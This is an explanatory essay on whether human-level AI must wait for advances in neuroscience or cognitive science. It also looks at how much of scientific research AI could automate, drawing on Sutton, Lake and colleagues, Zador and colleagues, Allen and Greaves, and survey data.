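# Which sciences human-level AI depends on, and how much of science AI could automate

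## What the two questions ask

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as reading a contract, planning a journey or recognising a face. Researchers disagree about what it would take for such systems to match people across the full range of these tasks. Some think AI cannot reach human level until neuroscience, cognitive science or some other field makes large advances, while others think learning algorithms, data and computing power are enough. Researchers also disagree about how much of the work of science in general, including designing experiments, AI could take over.

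Suppose a laboratory wants an AI that learns continuously, as people do. A new nurse learns the routines of a ward over a few weeks without forgetting earlier skills. The language models behind today's chatbots do not learn from each conversation in this way. Their makers update them centrally, every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). The laboratory could wait until neuroscience explains how brains learn new things without losing old ones, and then copy the mechanism. Or it could look for its own method, whether or not brains use anything like it.

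Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning (training by reward), founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to work on this problem by building agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They are starting from an algorithm of their own, which they discuss in the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Google researchers took an intermediate approach, based on what is known about sleep. According to *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*, a Turkish news report from DonanımHaber, the model keeps new information in a short-term store while it serves users. At intervals it stops taking input, moves that information into more lasting storage, and practises on examples that it generates itself.

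People disagree about whether the imagined laboratory could build human-level AI without waiting for advances in other sciences. They also disagree about how much of the work, its own or the neuroscientists', it could hand to AI.

### What counts as human level

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as a competent person. Cognitive work includes drafting a contract, interpreting a scan, and planning an experiment. It excludes manual work such as laying bricks and stitching wounds, although both involve plenty of thought.

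Researchers define the closely related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in different ways. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total. It leaves out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch. It also leaves out specialised professional know-how, which a definition based on work would include, so a system could in principle get full marks without being able to do a tax lawyer's job.

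Whether human-level AI is defined by abilities or by work affects which sciences it depends on. One of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list is storing new information in long-term memory, which they describe as the capability to learn continually. An AI that lacks it entirely cannot score above 90%, however well it does everything else. Their definition therefore requires continual learning, so human-level AI depends on any science that continual learning depends on. A definition by work leaves open whether continual learning is needed, because a system that keeps good written notes and gets another round of training every month could perhaps do nearly all cognitive jobs without it.

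Adding physical work changes the list of relevant sciences more drastically. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects, among other things, that this wording seems to exclude physical tasks like locomotion. If human level included a plumber's or a nurse's whole job, AI would also need hands, balance, a sense of touch and a power supply that lasts a shift. Robotics or materials science could then be the field that delays human-level AI. Both matter much less under the cognitive definition, because a system that only reads, reasons and writes doesn't need a body, unless learning to reason well turns out to require one.

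Human-level is also different from human-like. *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI* (Momennejad, 2022) separates three goals that researchers tend to conflate: behaviour that resembles people's, mechanisms that resemble the brain's, and success at an engineering task. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on another. Chess programs beat every human player, yet their sequences of moves do not resemble a person's, and according to Momennejad they contributed nothing to research on the brain. Human level, as defined above, concerns only how well a system does the work, whether or not it does so the way a brain does.

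### Brains, minds and neural networks

Neuroscience is the study of brains and nervous systems, from cells to behaviour. A neuroscientist might record the electrical activity of cells in a mouse's brain while the animal learns a maze. Cognitive science is the study of how minds perceive, learn, reason and use language, and it draws on psychology, linguistics, philosophy and computer modelling. A cognitive scientist might ask how many times a child has to hear a new word before using it correctly, and could answer without examining the brain. A laboratory interested in continual learning could look to neuroscience for a mechanism, and to cognitive science for a careful description of what the mechanism achieves, namely what people retain, what they lose, and after how much practice. Research that uses findings about brains to build AI, and AI to study brains, is called NeuroAI.

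Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function, loosely inspired by brain cells, with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. The computer takes an input, such as a picture or a stretch of text, and combines it with the parameters by multiplying and adding to produce an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. At first the parameters are more or less random and the output is useless. A training program improves the parameters by repeatedly measuring the error between the output and the right answer, working out whether raising each parameter would increase or reduce that error, and moving every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it.

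A network with a single parameter *w* is enough to show the arithmetic. Say it multiplies its input by *w*, that *w* is currently 2, and that the right answer for the input 3 is 9. The network outputs 6. Take the error to be the squared difference, (3*w* − 9)², which comes to 9. The slope of this error at *w* = 2 is −18, so the error falls as *w* rises. With a step size of 0.01, the program adds 0.18 to *w*, and the next output is 6.54, which is a little closer. For a network of any size the same step is

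θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the error on a batch of examples, ∇L for the list of slopes (one per parameter) and η for the step size. Training consists of a very large number of such steps. A learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns data into parameter values, and this rule is the core of the usual one.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. A model with more parameters needs more calculation to process each example, and more data means more examples, so training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters, data and compute without changing its basic design.

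The laboratory's difficulty is that nothing in the update rule protects what the parameters already encode. If a network trains on chemistry for a month and sees no French, the steps that reduce its errors in chemistry may well ruin its French. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as a model overwriting its representations of earlier tasks when it trains on new ones. A method for continual learning has to let a model learn from a stream of new data without this loss and without retraining from scratch.

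### Required, helpful, or a source of past ideas

People who say that AI "needs" neuroscience may mean any of these:

- Neuroscience is a required field: it must produce a new result before AI can reach human level.
- Neuroscience is a helpful field: its results would bring human-level AI sooner or make it cheaper, but AI could do without them.
- Neuroscience has supplied AI with ideas in the past.

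The field in question is always outside AI research. Nobody disputes that AI researchers will have to come up with something new if present systems fall short. Someone can think that learning algorithms, data and compute are enough without thinking that today's algorithms are enough. Sutton and Javed, for example, are looking for a better one.

These claims need very different support. The claim that continual learning requires neuroscience needs reasons to think that every approach without new neuroscience would fail, and one working method from elsewhere would refute it. To show that neuroscience is helpful, one only has to show that an approach based on the brain would be quicker or cheaper than the alternatives. The claim about the past needs only a record of who took which ideas from whom.

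That record doesn't prove that neuroscience is required, though it is sometimes offered as proof. Convolutional networks, a design for recognising images, show why, even though the idea for them did come from neuroscience. The neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel had found what they called simple and complex cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. Roughly, a simple cell responds to an edge at one place in view, and a complex cell responds to such an edge over a range of places. About four decades ago, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network called the Neocognitron in an explicit attempt to model these cells. Momennejad calls it the grandparent of modern convolutional networks, including LeNet in 1998 and AlexNet in 2012.

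But AI researchers might have had the idea without neuroscience. An engineer who had never heard of the visual cortex might have noticed that a cat's ear looks much the same in the left half of a photograph as in the right. One small detector could then search the whole picture, which takes far fewer parameters than a separate detector for every position. Maybe nobody would have thought of this for another twenty years, in which case neuroscience was very helpful. We can't tell from the historical record, because it only shows how people did reach the idea.

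There is a second gap in the inference, and it concerns timing. Fukushima used a finding that neuroscientists had already made. A required field is one that must still produce something new. Even if AI could never have recognised images without Hubel and Wiesel, that would leave open whether it is now waiting for any further discovery about brains. The same goes for Google's sleep method: if it works, it will be because engineers made use of existing knowledge about memory. (The inference also fails in reverse. A field that has given AI nothing so far might still hold the missing piece.)

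### The stages of research

AI might do some parts of scientific work well and others badly, so we divide the work into research stages to answer the question about automation. *Automating the practice of science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) defines automation as the use of technology to carry out scientific tasks that human scientists have traditionally performed. The table sets out six stages for two imaginary projects on the same theme, one in an AI laboratory and one in a neuroscience laboratory.

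| Research stage | AI laboratory | Neuroscience laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a question | Why does a network lose an old skill when it learns a new one? | How does a mouse keep an old memory while it forms a new one? |
| Forming a hypothesis | New training overwrites a small group of parameters on which the old skill depends | Sleep after learning protects the older memory |
| Designing an experiment | Train two copies on task A, then on task B, but in one copy hold fixed the parameters that matter most for A | Teach two groups of mice one maze, then another, and keep one group awake after the second |
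| Running it | Start the training jobs and restart any that crash | House, train and watch the animals for weeks |
| Analysing the result | Compare the two copies' scores on task A | Compare errors in the first maze, and allow for the stress of lost sleep |
| Checking and reporting | Repeat with other tasks and random starting points, then publish the code and results | Repeat with new animals, ideally in another laboratory, then publish |

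Most of the stages are cognitive work in both columns. The exception is running the experiment, which a program can do in the AI laboratory but which requires someone to handle mice in the neuroscience laboratory. Musslick and colleagues give invasive brain recordings as an example of a task that can't be automated without advanced robotics, and note that such tasks can be harder to automate than purely intellectual ones. So an AI that could do all the cognitive work in neuroscience would still depend on people or robots for the rest.

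### Degrees of automation

"AI does the research" can describe different arrangements. The weakest is assistance, in which a scientist still carries out the stage but uses AI for help. For example, the scientist designs the comparison between the two networks and asks a language model to find earlier papers or tidy up some code.

AI automates a stage under human direction when the scientist hands the stage over and gets a result back. In the AI laboratory, a scientist might ask a system to run forty versions of the comparison and find which best preserved task A. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes such a system as an automated research assistant. People supply the goal and the initial hypothesis, the system chooses and takes a series of actions to reach that goal, and control then returns to the scientist.

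AI carries out a whole project when it goes from a broad aim to a checked result without a person doing or approving the steps in between. It would have to choose the question about forgetting, think of the overwriting hypothesis, and notice if the experiment had failed to test it.

Researchers have proposed several numbered scales for this, and the same number often means different things on different scales. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses levels 0 to 5. At level 0, AI is an ordinary tool. Level 1 covers single tasks and level 2 covers several linked tasks, with people stepping in repeatedly. A level 3 system works in a closed loop, designing an experiment, running it, learning from the result and choosing the next one without a person in between. People still set the question and the range of possible experiments. A level 4 system carries out whole projects, and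 people set only the high-level goals, resources and limits. At level 5, the system also identifies which problems are important.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) also proposes a scale from 0 to 5, but for individual tasks within AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. At 2 the AI assists, at 3 it does large chunks of the work under close direction, at 4 it leads while a person supervises, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement. An AI could therefore score 5 for watching over a training run while people still make every important decision in the project. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has adopted this scale. Its description of the top level, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, is closer to a whole project, in which the AI would identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution,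 and deploy it.

Surveys can rate the same program very differently. The AI Scientist, a system from 2024, takes a machine-learning idea through code and analysis to a written paper and a simulated peer review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts it at level 4, the top of that survey's scale, because its results feed back into its next steps. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has a scale with the same numbers but puts it at level 2, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", because people keep the authority to accept or reject what it produces. The ratings are compatible because the scales measure different things. A claim that AI has "automated research" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which stages the AI carried out, who chose the question and who checked the answer.

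These levels don't measure quality. King points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. One level also usually doesn't fit a whole laboratory, so *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on a mathematics and search model, recommends describing autonomy task by task.

### Why the questions belong together

If human-level AI depends on another science, it could arrive sooner if AI can speed up that science. Suppose that it requires a result from neuroscience that human researchers would need forty years to find at their present pace. If AI could take over most of the work, the wait might be far shorter. But if the slow part is raising animals and recording their brain activity, and AI can't speed that up, the wait stays close to forty years. If no outside science is required, automation matters mainly through its effect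 on AI research itself. Human-level AI could, by definition, do nearly all the thinking that science involves, including designing experiments and interpreting their results. The open question is how much AI systems can do before they reach that level, because only those systems could shorten the wait for it.

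## The view that AI needs a science of the mind and brain

Researchers who expect human-level AI to wait for another science mostly name neuroscience or cognitive science. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence rests on many specific mechanisms, rather than on one general learning rule with enough data.
2. Engineers are unlikely to hit on these mechanisms by blind search.
3. Brains are the only working example of general intelligence, so the dependable way to find the mechanisms is to study brains and the behaviour they produce.
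4. Human-level AI therefore has to wait for the sciences that do this.

No single author puts it in exactly this form, and several accept something like the first three steps without the fourth.

Much depends on step 2, and an example shows when it holds. Suppose intelligence needs 12 separate mechanisms and engineers can think of ten possible designs for each. If nothing works until all 12 are right, they face a trillion combinations, with no partial success to guide them. If each correct mechanism measurably improves the system by itself, they can test one at a time and need at most 120 trials. Neuroscience would be nearly indispensable in the first case, because it could rule out most of the candidate designs, but would only save some time in the second.

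Neural network training follows the slope of the error, so it isn't a blind search. But it only adjusts parameters within a design people chose, to reduce an error people chose to measure. People who hold this view think today's systems fall short in their design or in the choice of what to measure.

### How much there is to find

*Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI* (Grace, 2016) summarizes a conversation between the forecasting project AI Impacts and Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher. Bach thinks that to build human-level AI, people must first understand mental representations, the form in which a mind holds what it knows, and the overall architecture of a mind, meaning how parts such as perception, memory and motivation fit together. He estimates that about 12 to 200 "regularities like backpropagation" remain to be understood. (Backpropagation is the method that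 calculates how the error of a many-layered network changes with each of its weights.) He also rejects the idea that a person is just reinforcement learning run on an enormous computer, because he thinks our primate heritage provides most of what is interesting about human minds and motives.

Bach bases the range on known gaps in understanding and on the complexity of the genome. Its upper end is nearly 17 times its lower end, so it is little help in predicting dates. Researchers might find them all within a few decades if the true number is near 12, but they might need far longer if it is near 200.

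In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves responded to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who predicts a "singularity" by 2045, when ever smarter machines surpass all human abilities. Allen and Greaves expected progress to be slow because of what they call the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways, so each advance tends to reveal more work.

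They think the brain is an extreme case. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast it with a computer, whose billions of transistors are identical, so someone who understands one understands them all. They argue that evolution has spent millions of years fitting each brain structure to its own job, so each may need a separate explanation. They add that brain science advances irregularly, with unpredictable insights between long stretches of laboratory work, which steady growth in computing power would not change.

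Some AI researchers had shared this pessimism. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked participants when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that, of 89 participants, 26 chose "within the next 100 years or more" and 19 chose never. Only five thought people already understood enough.

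Those are opinions, though, as are Allen and Greaves's, rather than measurements. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* restates their essay as numbered premises and finds too little support for the important ones. To show that researchers will miss a particular date, one would need comparable measures of how fast brain science and AI are moving and how much remains to be done, even if progress is slow and there is far to go.

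Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had adapted the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book, apparently without reading it, and had not answered its arguments. Kurzweil also uses the size of the genome to argue against claims about the brain's complexity, as quoted in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) from an earlier dispute with the biologist PZ Myers. He says that the human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, that it is repetitive enough to compress without loss to about 50 million, and that the brain's inborn design has to come from those bytes.

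The genome is too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain. If a brain has a hundred billion neurons with a thousand connections each, which is on the low side, it has 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than a hundred billion. A full list would therefore take about 460 trillion bytes, some nine million times the size of the compressed genome. The genome has to contain rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly, and experience must supply much of the rest.

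That is a good reply to anyone who thinks every circuit needs a separate explanation. It is a weaker objection to the complexity brake itself, because fifty million bytes of rules is still a great deal to discover, and a short set of rules can have consequences that take decades to work out. According to Skepticblog, Kurzweil and Myers also agreed that nobody can reverse engineer the brain from the genome alone and that researchers have to examine the brain. Bach also uses the genome's complexity as a reason to think that a sizeable but finite number of discoveries remain. Both sides can accept that the genome limits how much there is to discover.

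### What the missing mechanisms might be

Cognitive scientists have a fairly specific list. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, distinguish recognising patterns from building models. A system that recognises patterns learns which features of its input go with which answers. A system that builds models works out what caused the input, and can use the model to explain, imagine and plan. They think people do the second from infancy, with the help of what they call "start-up software":

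- Intuitive physics is the expectation that objects persist, are solid and move in possible ways.
- Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs.

Two further ingredients let people learn such models quickly. One is compositionality, the ability to build new concepts out of familiar parts. The other is learning to learn, in which earlier tasks make later ones easier.

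"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses Frostbite, a 1983 video game, as its main example. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, avoids bears and freezing water, and has to get inside before time runs out. In 2015, researchers trained a neural network called DQN on 49 such games by reinforcement learning, with the screen as its input and the score as its reward. It reached human level or better on 29 of them but did badly at Frostbite. After about 924 hours of play, it scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after roughly two hours' practice. Later versions reached 96% but still needed long training. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video and then matched or beat the professional's score within 20 minutes, though the test was informal and they had an interest in a result that supported their theory.

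Lake and colleagues then imagine changing the goal. A person who knows Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or try to beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. The DQN would need retraining for each new goal. I think this is the better half of the example, because a slow learner might still learn a model of the game, whereas a learner that can't switch goals probably has only a set of reactions.

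A reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison was unfair, because people arrive at the game with years of experience of objects and other games, while the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch. But if people do well because of what they already know, an AI could perhaps get the same advantage from long training on other material, without waiting for cognitive science. Lake and colleagues themselves expect that future networks might either have such knowledge built in or learn it from related tasks. A language model trained on text about ice and igloos starts with more than the DQN did, so Frostbite is evidence that these ingredients matter but only weak evidence that cognitive scientists have to supply them.

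Neuroscientists tend to focus on abilities that people share with other animals. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper with 27 authors, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) argue that animals already have the basic ingredients of intelligence, such as adaptability, flexibility and the ability to generalise from a few observations. They locate these abilities in the circuits that link perception to movement, which evolution has been refining for hundreds of millions of years. If AI could match a mouse in these abilities, they say, the remaining step to human level would be considerably smaller. Starting with mice would also be practical, because neuroscientists can experiment on them.

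They propose an "embodied Turing test" to measure progress. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The embodied version compares how an artificial system and an animal deal with the physical world. The test depends on the species, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would begin with abilities found in worms and move up through flies, fish and rodents to primates. They would do much of the work with simulated animals in virtual environments, then put successful designs into robots. The tests would cover abilities such as continual learning and lifelong memory.

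Zador and colleagues call for researchers trained in both neuroscience and AI, a shared computing facility on the scale of a particle accelerator, and more basic research on how brains compute. They admit that the hardest part will be telling which details of the brain's circuitry, biophysics and chemistry matter for AI.

If human-level AI means AI that can do cognitive work, an artificial beaver is relevant only if abstract thought depends on skills like dam-building. Zador and colleagues believe that it does. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that reasoning is a recent trick that works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. But they also note that programs beat every human at chess, while no machine can walk to the shelf, take down the set and put out the pieces. At least some abstract skill, then, evidently doesn't depend on sensorimotor skill. They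 could fairly answer that chess is narrow and that the same programs fail in unfamiliar situations. But their criticisms of language models' reasoning describe the systems of 2022, before ChatGPT, and should carry little weight now.

Adam Marblestone, one of the 27, has since made a narrower proposal. In an interview at the end of 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how brains do so much when language models, with far more data, still have a small fraction of a person's capabilities. Marblestone thinks that the difference lies in the brain's reward functions more than in its architecture. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains the idea with a scheme from Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems that interact:

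- A learning subsystem starts out more or less random, like an untrained network, and learns from experience during the animal's life.
- A steering subsystem is mostly hardwired, and it sets the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape the learning.

Suppose that a crude hardwired circuit makes a young monkey flinch at anything small that scuttles. The learning subsystem comes to predict the flinch, and soon it can do so from a rustle in the leaves or the sight of a log where spiders live. The monkey has then learned to fear things that the hardwired circuit doesn't recognise.

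In the notation of the training rule given earlier, the usual method reduces one error L for the whole network. In Marblestone's picture evolution has provided many, possibly a different one for each part of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The rule for part *i* would look more like

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η∇Lᵢ(θ)

where Lᵢ is the error that evolution has set for that part. (Brains may not calculate slopes at all. The point is only that there are many targets where a language model in basic training has one, its error in predicting the next word.)

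If this is right, AI mainly lacks well-chosen targets, and its existing learning machinery may be adequate. That would fit the genome's small size, because targets can take much less information to specify than connections. AI would also need much less from neuroscience than Allen and Greaves think, since researchers could concentrate on the steering subsystem. But this is still a hypothesis about brains, and even if it is true, AI developers might find good enough targets of their own by trial and error.

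### Who says required and who says helpful

Allen and Greaves make the clearest claim that AI requires a particular science. "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software," they write. As AI Impacts lays out the argument, however, the software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Brain science is required only if the last two routes fail. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the case against duplication in *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, arguing that a detailed enough simulation would not depend on understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves's case against building from scratch relied mainly on the slow progress of AI research. They were writing in 2011, a year before AlexNet, so this part of their case most needs redoing.

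Bach also says that people must understand representations and architecture before they can build human-level AI. His claim is about what they need to know and leaves open which field will work it out. AI researchers could do so while building systems, without waiting for neuroscience.

Lake and colleagues think that whether AI needs cognitive science depends on the goal. A machine that learns and thinks *like* people would need the ingredients of human intelligence they describe. But they call AI research that takes no inspiration from minds or brains "perfectly reasonable and useful", and say that their paper has little bearing on it. So they see cognitive science as helpful for human-level AI.

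Zador and colleagues mostly claim that neuroscience would "accelerate" progress, which makes it helpful rather than required. At one point they go further and call it "quite likely" that AI needs new inspiration from natural intelligence. They also reject the comparison with aircraft, because aircraft designers were not trying to match birds. Marblestone's proposal is about what makes brains effective. Showing that AI requires neuroscience would take a further argument that engineers can't find good reward functions without it.

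Few people who hold this view defend step 4 as it stands. The version with the most support is that AI is more likely to reach human level, and will do so sooner, with a science of the mind and brain than without one.

### What AI researchers answered in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom asked a wider group which research approaches "might contribute the most" to what they called high-level machine intelligence. They defined this as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could tick as many approaches as they liked from a list of 17 options, of which these are some:

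| Option | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine perception, memory, planning and so on) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found through computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (AI with a body, such as a robot) | 34.9% |
| Methods currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
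| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Of 549 people invited, 170 replied. They came from four groups: 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 26 belonged to the Greek AI association, and 29 were among the 100 most cited living authors in AI. The largest group therefore had a prior commitment to building general AI, and only 10% of the Greek association replied. A different mix of groups would have changed at least some results, since 46% of the general-intelligence group selected whole brain emulation and none of the most cited authors did.

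Support for cognitive science came mainly from people in other fields. According to the results page on PT-AI, the conference's website, 107 respondents were computer scientists, 14 came from psychology or cognitive science, and three came from biology or neuroscience. About 81 people must have ticked cognitive science, far more than the 14 who worked in it or in psychology.

But the poll can't show that anyone thought cognitive science was required, because people who considered it indispensable and people who considered it merely useful would tick the same box. The percentages add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five options, and many of those who chose cognitive science may also have chosen neural networks, hardware or data. Only about 14 more people chose cognitive science than neural networks.

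Müller and Bostrom describe the particular options as "not of much significance". They put the question first partly to make people think about what such a machine involves before giving a date for it. They found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. Respondents who chose cognitive science would probably have given later dates if they had believed that AI must wait for a slow science. The answers are also more than a decade old and predate every large language model.

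### Who is paying for the approach now

The Astera Institute, founded in 2020, is making one of the largest financial commitments to this view. In February 2026, its co-founder Jed McCaleb announced more than $1 billion over the next decade for AGI research that takes its ideas from the brain. Dileep George, who came from Google DeepMind and had earlier helped develop a theory of how the neocortex learns, was named head of the AI work (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). In December 2025, Astera (2025) had promised over $600 million across ten years for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is known for research on how the brain recognises faces and is another author of the white paper. The two sums may overlap.

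Tsao's programme starts from the hypothesis that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as a language builds sentences from words and grammar. Her team will first record the activity of large numbers of neurons while subjects see many kinds of things and behave in many ways, and try to identify the units and rules. The team will then write patterns into the brain and check whether they create or change a perception as the rules predict. This is a stricter test than recording alone, because a theory can fit recorded activity by accident but is much less likely to predict what an artificial pattern will do. Astera acknowledges that the hypothesis may be wrong.

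George's division works on problems listed in Astera's *Neuro-AI*: how an agent can keep learning as its surroundings change, how it can tell which of its actions earned a reward when rewards are rare, how planning arises, and which structures are needed to reason about hypothetical situations. The division measures its progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI. The plan is for George's engineers to get design ideas from Tsao's findings, and for Tsao to get ideas for experiments from the difficulties the engineers run into.

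McCaleb does not claim that other approaches will fail, and he expects scaling to keep producing results. He argues that promising alternatives get too little attention because nearly all AI research pursues scaling. He also thinks that systems modelled on the brain could be more efficient and easier to align with human values. None of this requires step 4. An approach that few others are pursuing can be worth a billion dollars even if the chance that AI depends on it is fairly small.

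## The view that learning and computing power are enough

Researchers who think learning and computing power are enough often cite Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use more computation eventually far outperform methods that rely on human knowledge. The lesson is bitter because researchers like to build what they know into their systems. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from researchers who scale up search and learning.

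Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Computers improve little over the few years of a typical project, so expert knowledge looks like the only way to make a program better, but over longer periods they become much more powerful. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated that ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, if expert knowledge makes a chess program play as well as a simple searching program would on a computer ten times as fast, the simple program catches up after 6.7 years, unless the expert program can also make good use of the faster computer. Sutton accepts that it could in principle, but he thinks hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make this harder.

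He gives four examples:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to program an understanding of the game, and the result dismayed them.
- In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge. Success came about 20 years after chess, from search combined with learning from games that the program played against itself.
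- In speech recognition, entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, a US defence research agency, used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that did much more computation.
- In vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or other features that people had designed. Modern neural networks keep only convolution and a few similar assumptions, and they perform much better.

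Sutton chose these four cases himself, and in each it is fairly easy to tell whether a program has succeeded. The vision case also supports his view less clearly than the others. The general method that won there uses convolution, an idea Fukushima took from research on the visual cortex, so it still contains a small piece of neuroscience.

The essay conflicts with cognitive science more than with neuroscience. Sutton tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects and multiple agents, which are close to the "start-up software" that Lake and colleagues recommend. He wants researchers to build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself. A learning rule copied from the brain would be such a method, so the essay doesn't rule it out.

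### Sutton on language models

Sutton doesn't treat the essay as an argument for scaling up language models, though many people do. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that these models use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from their training text. He expects them to reach the limits of that text and then lose to systems that learn from experience, by trying things and seeing what happens.

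One way to do this is temporal difference learning, which Sutton helped invent. The system keeps an estimate V(*s*) of how well things will turn out from its present situation *s*. When it moves to a new situation *s′* and receives a reward *r*, it applies the rule

V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + η[*r* + V(*s′*) − V(*s*)]

where η is a step size, as before. Say a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, captures a piece, and now estimates 0.60. There is no reward until the game ends, so *r* is 0 and the bracket comes to 0.10. With η = 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises to 0.51. The same difference of 0.10 can reinforce the capture straight away, long before anyone has won.

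Sutton says that language models lack this, because they learn what a person would say and get no sign afterwards of whether that was right. Patel objected that developers already use reinforcement learning on language models after training on text, and that one such model had won a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is special because a program can work out the consequences of assumptions by calculation, but has to learn how the physical world behaves.

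Patel also asked why learning from experience couldn't start with a language model. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said it has always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into it. This argument rests on history, and Sutton called the bitter lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70.

Sutton also thinks current learning algorithms have a basic fault. Gradient descent, the training rule that follows the slope of the error downwards, finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but he thinks nothing in it favours solutions that carry over to new ones. He therefore expects AI to need a new idea, and he is looking for it within AI research. He says that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, which is close to what Zador and colleagues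 say about mice.

### The comparison with flight

Sutton's examples suggest that engineers can ignore how people think about chess. Whether they can also ignore how brains work is a separate question, which people often discuss by analogy with the history of flight. Moravec, as quoted by Shulman and Bostrom, argued that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it, and that brains do the same for intelligence.

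In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo uses the comparison between birds and planes against arguments like the complexity brake. He says evolution typically produces complex, mysterious and efficient things, even where a simple and inefficient design would do almost as well for human purposes. A bird's wing grows, flaps and folds, for example, but an aircraft can fly without doing any of these. If so, the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build.

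The same history of flight can also support the case for studying the brain. According to the forum post *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, the Wright brothers studied birds at length. They contributed to simple theories of how wings produce lift, tested these in wind tunnels and used what they learned to build gliders.

Both accounts can be right. The Wright brothers built an aircraft without knowing how feathers grow, so engineers can evidently copy what a natural system achieves without understanding all of it. But the Wrights did need a theory of lift, which applies to both birds and aircraft and which they could test in a wind tunnel without studying birds. The equivalent for AI would be a theory of learning that applies to both brains and machines. Neuroscience might supply one, but so might mathematics or experiments on neural networks.

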